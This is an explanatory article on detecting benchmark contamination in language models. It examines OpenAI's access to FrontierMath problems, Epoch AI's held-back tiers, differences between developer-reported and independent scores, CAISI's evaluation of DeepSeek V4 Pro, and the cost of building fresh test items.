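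The researchers concluded that much of the stronger models' apparent forecasting skill was recall of what had happened. Google's Gemini models also gave more extreme probabilities on the earlier questions, as expected of models that have memorized the outcomes. Anthropic's models gained as much accuracy without giving more extreme probabilities, so checking only for overconfidence would have missed them.

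Later questions may be harder. A model with an earlier training cut-off can serve as a control, because some questions date from between the two models' cut-offs. Suppose the newer model scores 80% on those questions and 65% on questions later than both cut-offs, while the older model scores 68% and 63%. The newer model's score drops by 15 points and the older model's by 5. A difference in difficulty would not easily explain the extra 10-point drop.

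*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) proposes a related test that compares several benchmarks to look for scores that became inflated after one of the benchmarks came out.

### Who held FrontierMath's problems

The easiest way to arrange a comparison is to keep part of the test private when it is made. *GIM* (2026) compares 47 model configurations on the public and private parts of a benchmark. The two sets of ability estimates were correlated at about 0.97, and no model did conspicuously better on the public part. If the public items first appeared with the paper, the models could not have been trained on them, and the agreement mainly shows that the two parts are equally hard. This is still useful, because anyone who finds a gap between the two parts in later models will know that it was not there at the start.

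FrontierMath is a harder case because OpenAI commissioned 300 of its problems and owns them, as Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose this, and received it only shortly before OpenAI announced its model o3 in December 2024. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's involvement.

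In a comment on the LessWrong forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu called this a mistake and said that OpenAI had agreed, though only verbally, not to train on the problems. Other commenters replied that OpenAI could still benefit by using the scores to decide which experiments and model versions to pursue, which a promise not to train on the problems would not cover.

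Epoch AI kept some FrontierMath material back. In early 2026, the private part of the benchmark had 290 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 48 in Tier 4, the hardest, according to Epoch's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

| | OpenAI had problem and solution | OpenAI had the problem only | OpenAI had neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 237 | 53 | 0 |
| Tier 4 | 28 | 0 | 20 |

A developer that has a question can try to solve it with its own staff or models, so the comparison within Tiers 1–3 tests only whether access to Epoch's solutions helped. Tier 4 allows a cleaner but much smaller comparison.

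Epoch AI has published results for three OpenAI models. In the figures for GPT-5 Pro, from Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a problem counts as solved if the model solved it in either of two runs.

| Model and tier | Problems with solutions OpenAI had | Problems with solutions Epoch held back |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
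| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

On Tier 4, all three models did better on the problems that OpenAI had never seen. Epoch wrote that there was "no evidence of over-fitting" in GPT-5.2 Pro's result. It noted that neither difference was statistically significant for GPT-5.4 Pro.

The samples are too small for a precise comparison. On Tiers 1–3, the 95% interval for GPT-5.4 Pro's gap runs from about −5 to 25 points, which is consistent with either no inflation or a large amount. On Tier 4, if access had raised a model's score from 30% to 50%, comparing 28 problems with 20 would detect the increase only about 30% of the time.

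The Tier 4 results are also a little odd, because GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro both scored higher on the 20 held-back problems than on the other 28, the opposite of what a leak would produce. An exact test gives p-values of about 0.03 and 0.07 for these gaps, respectively. The three models faced the same problems, so their results are not independent evidence. Apart from chance, the most likely explanation is that the held-back problems are easier. In that case, a leak could have raised scores on the other 28 without reversing the gap.

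Testing other developers' models could settle this, because OpenAI is the only developer with access. In 2026, Epoch tested Google's AI co-mathematician on Tier 4, entering the problems itself so that the system's developers never saw them. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that the system solved 23 of the 48 problems. Counting how many of those 23 came from each part would help show whether the held-back problems are easier.

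A model may be able to solve a held-back problem using ideas that are already published. GPT-5.4 Pro apparently solved one Tier 4 problem with the help of a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had not known that the preprint existed.

The comparison becomes less useful as scores approach 100%. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 98% on Tier 4. If that score covers all 41 private problems in the revised version, the model missed only one, which leaves little room for a difference between the problems OpenAI had and those it did not. However, OpenAI's access to some of the problems can hardly explain the score, since the model must also have solved nearly every problem that OpenAI did not have.

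### When an outside score is lower than the developer's

OpenAI announced in December 2024 that o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*. Epoch's own test the following April found about 10%, according to Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*. The two tests were not the same, so the difference does not necessarily indicate a leak. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used better supporting software, given the model more computing time, or run it on an earlier set of 180 problems instead of 290. OpenAI also said that it had tuned o3 for speed.

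CAISI (2026) found a similar difference in a government evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were roughly two months old. On CAISI's benchmarks, it was closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old.

CAISI committed to its list of nine benchmarks beforehand, so it did not pick them by their results. Two of them were not public. In PortBench, which CAISI built, a model rewrites a program in another programming language. The ARC-AGI-2 set tests abstract reasoning. The table shows these two alongside two public tests.

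| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science, public) | 90% | 87% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming, public) | 74% | 73% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (programming, private) | 44% | 41% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (reasoning, semi-private) | 46% | – | 63% | 79% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro nearly matches Opus 4.6 on the public science test but trails it by 16 or 17 points on the private ones. That could be a sign of contamination, but the result depends heavily on which model DeepSeek is compared with. DeepSeek scores 30 points lower on the private programming test than on the public one. Opus 4.6 scores 19 points lower, which would leave 11 points of DeepSeek's drop unexplained. The unexplained part would be 27 points if the comparison were with GPT-5.5, which drops by only 3, and zero if it were with GPT-5.4 mini,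 which drops by 32.

GPT-5.4 mini is the most suitable of the three for comparison, because it is closest to DeepSeek's model in CAISI's overall ratings. By ConStat's reasoning, a model that scores 44% on PortBench should score about 74% on SWE-bench Verified, and DeepSeek's model does. The comparison is rough, since the two benchmarks set different tasks and GPT-5.4 mini may itself have benefited from SWE-bench Verified being public. But these figures give little reason to suspect that DeepSeek trained on the test.

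Much of the difference between two months and eight may therefore come from the choice of benchmarks. DeepSeek reported tests on which its model did well, and CAISI's suite gave more weight to tasks on which it did badly. The software and text limits may also have mattered. CAISI ran the programming and hacking tests with a ready-made agent from Inspect, an evaluation toolkit, and limited how much text each model could process. CAISI says its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators'. But it reproduced DeepSeek's result on GPQA-Diamond, which makes a faulty installation unlikely.

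CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, so it has a stake in how a Chinese competitor is judged. Committing to the benchmarks in advance partly addresses that concern, but outsiders cannot check a private test until somebody publishes or repeats it.

### What fresh items cost and how long they last

Only 57% of the drafts for GSM1k were kept, so an evaluator who needs 500 items of that kind should plan for nearly 900 drafts. Hard questions cost far more. Working from Epoch's job advertisements, a commenter on LessWrong estimated that each FrontierMath problem would cost $300 to $1,000 in payment, and the whole project $400,000 to $2 million, assuming about 1,000 problems. At those rates, 500 accepted problems would cost $150,000 to $500,000, not including the cost of checking them. A bank's evaluator pays much less because new loan applications arrive every day, but may have to wait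 years to learn which borrowers default.

Fresh items become less useful once a developer has received them, because it could then train on them. Zhang and colleagues had to send GSM1k to commercial developers to test those developers' models, and believed that developers do not usually train on such data. As a precaution, they held back a few finished problems for comparison in case the rest leaked. When Epoch tested DeepSeek-V3.2, it kept its problems from the developer by running the model on another company's servers, after checking on public benchmarks that the model performed equally well there. This is possible only when the developer has released the weights.

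Publishing a test item shortens its useful life further. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) warns that models may have partly absorbed a benchmark within a few months of its creation. The researchers had kept their own test, first described in late 2025, off the public web, but still compared models with different training cut-offs to look for leaks. Zhang and colleagues promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025, or sooner if three unrelated open models reached 95% on it. They reasoned that the problems would be too easy to matter by then.

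All 68 Erdős problems on Epoch AI's (2026) list were still unsolved in August 2026, so no model with an earlier training cut-off can have memorised a solution. For later models, Epoch proposes dropping every problem solved before the model's cut-off and comparing all models on the rest. This keeps the comparison fair, but the test shrinks as problems are solved, and the remaining problems will tend to be the hardest.
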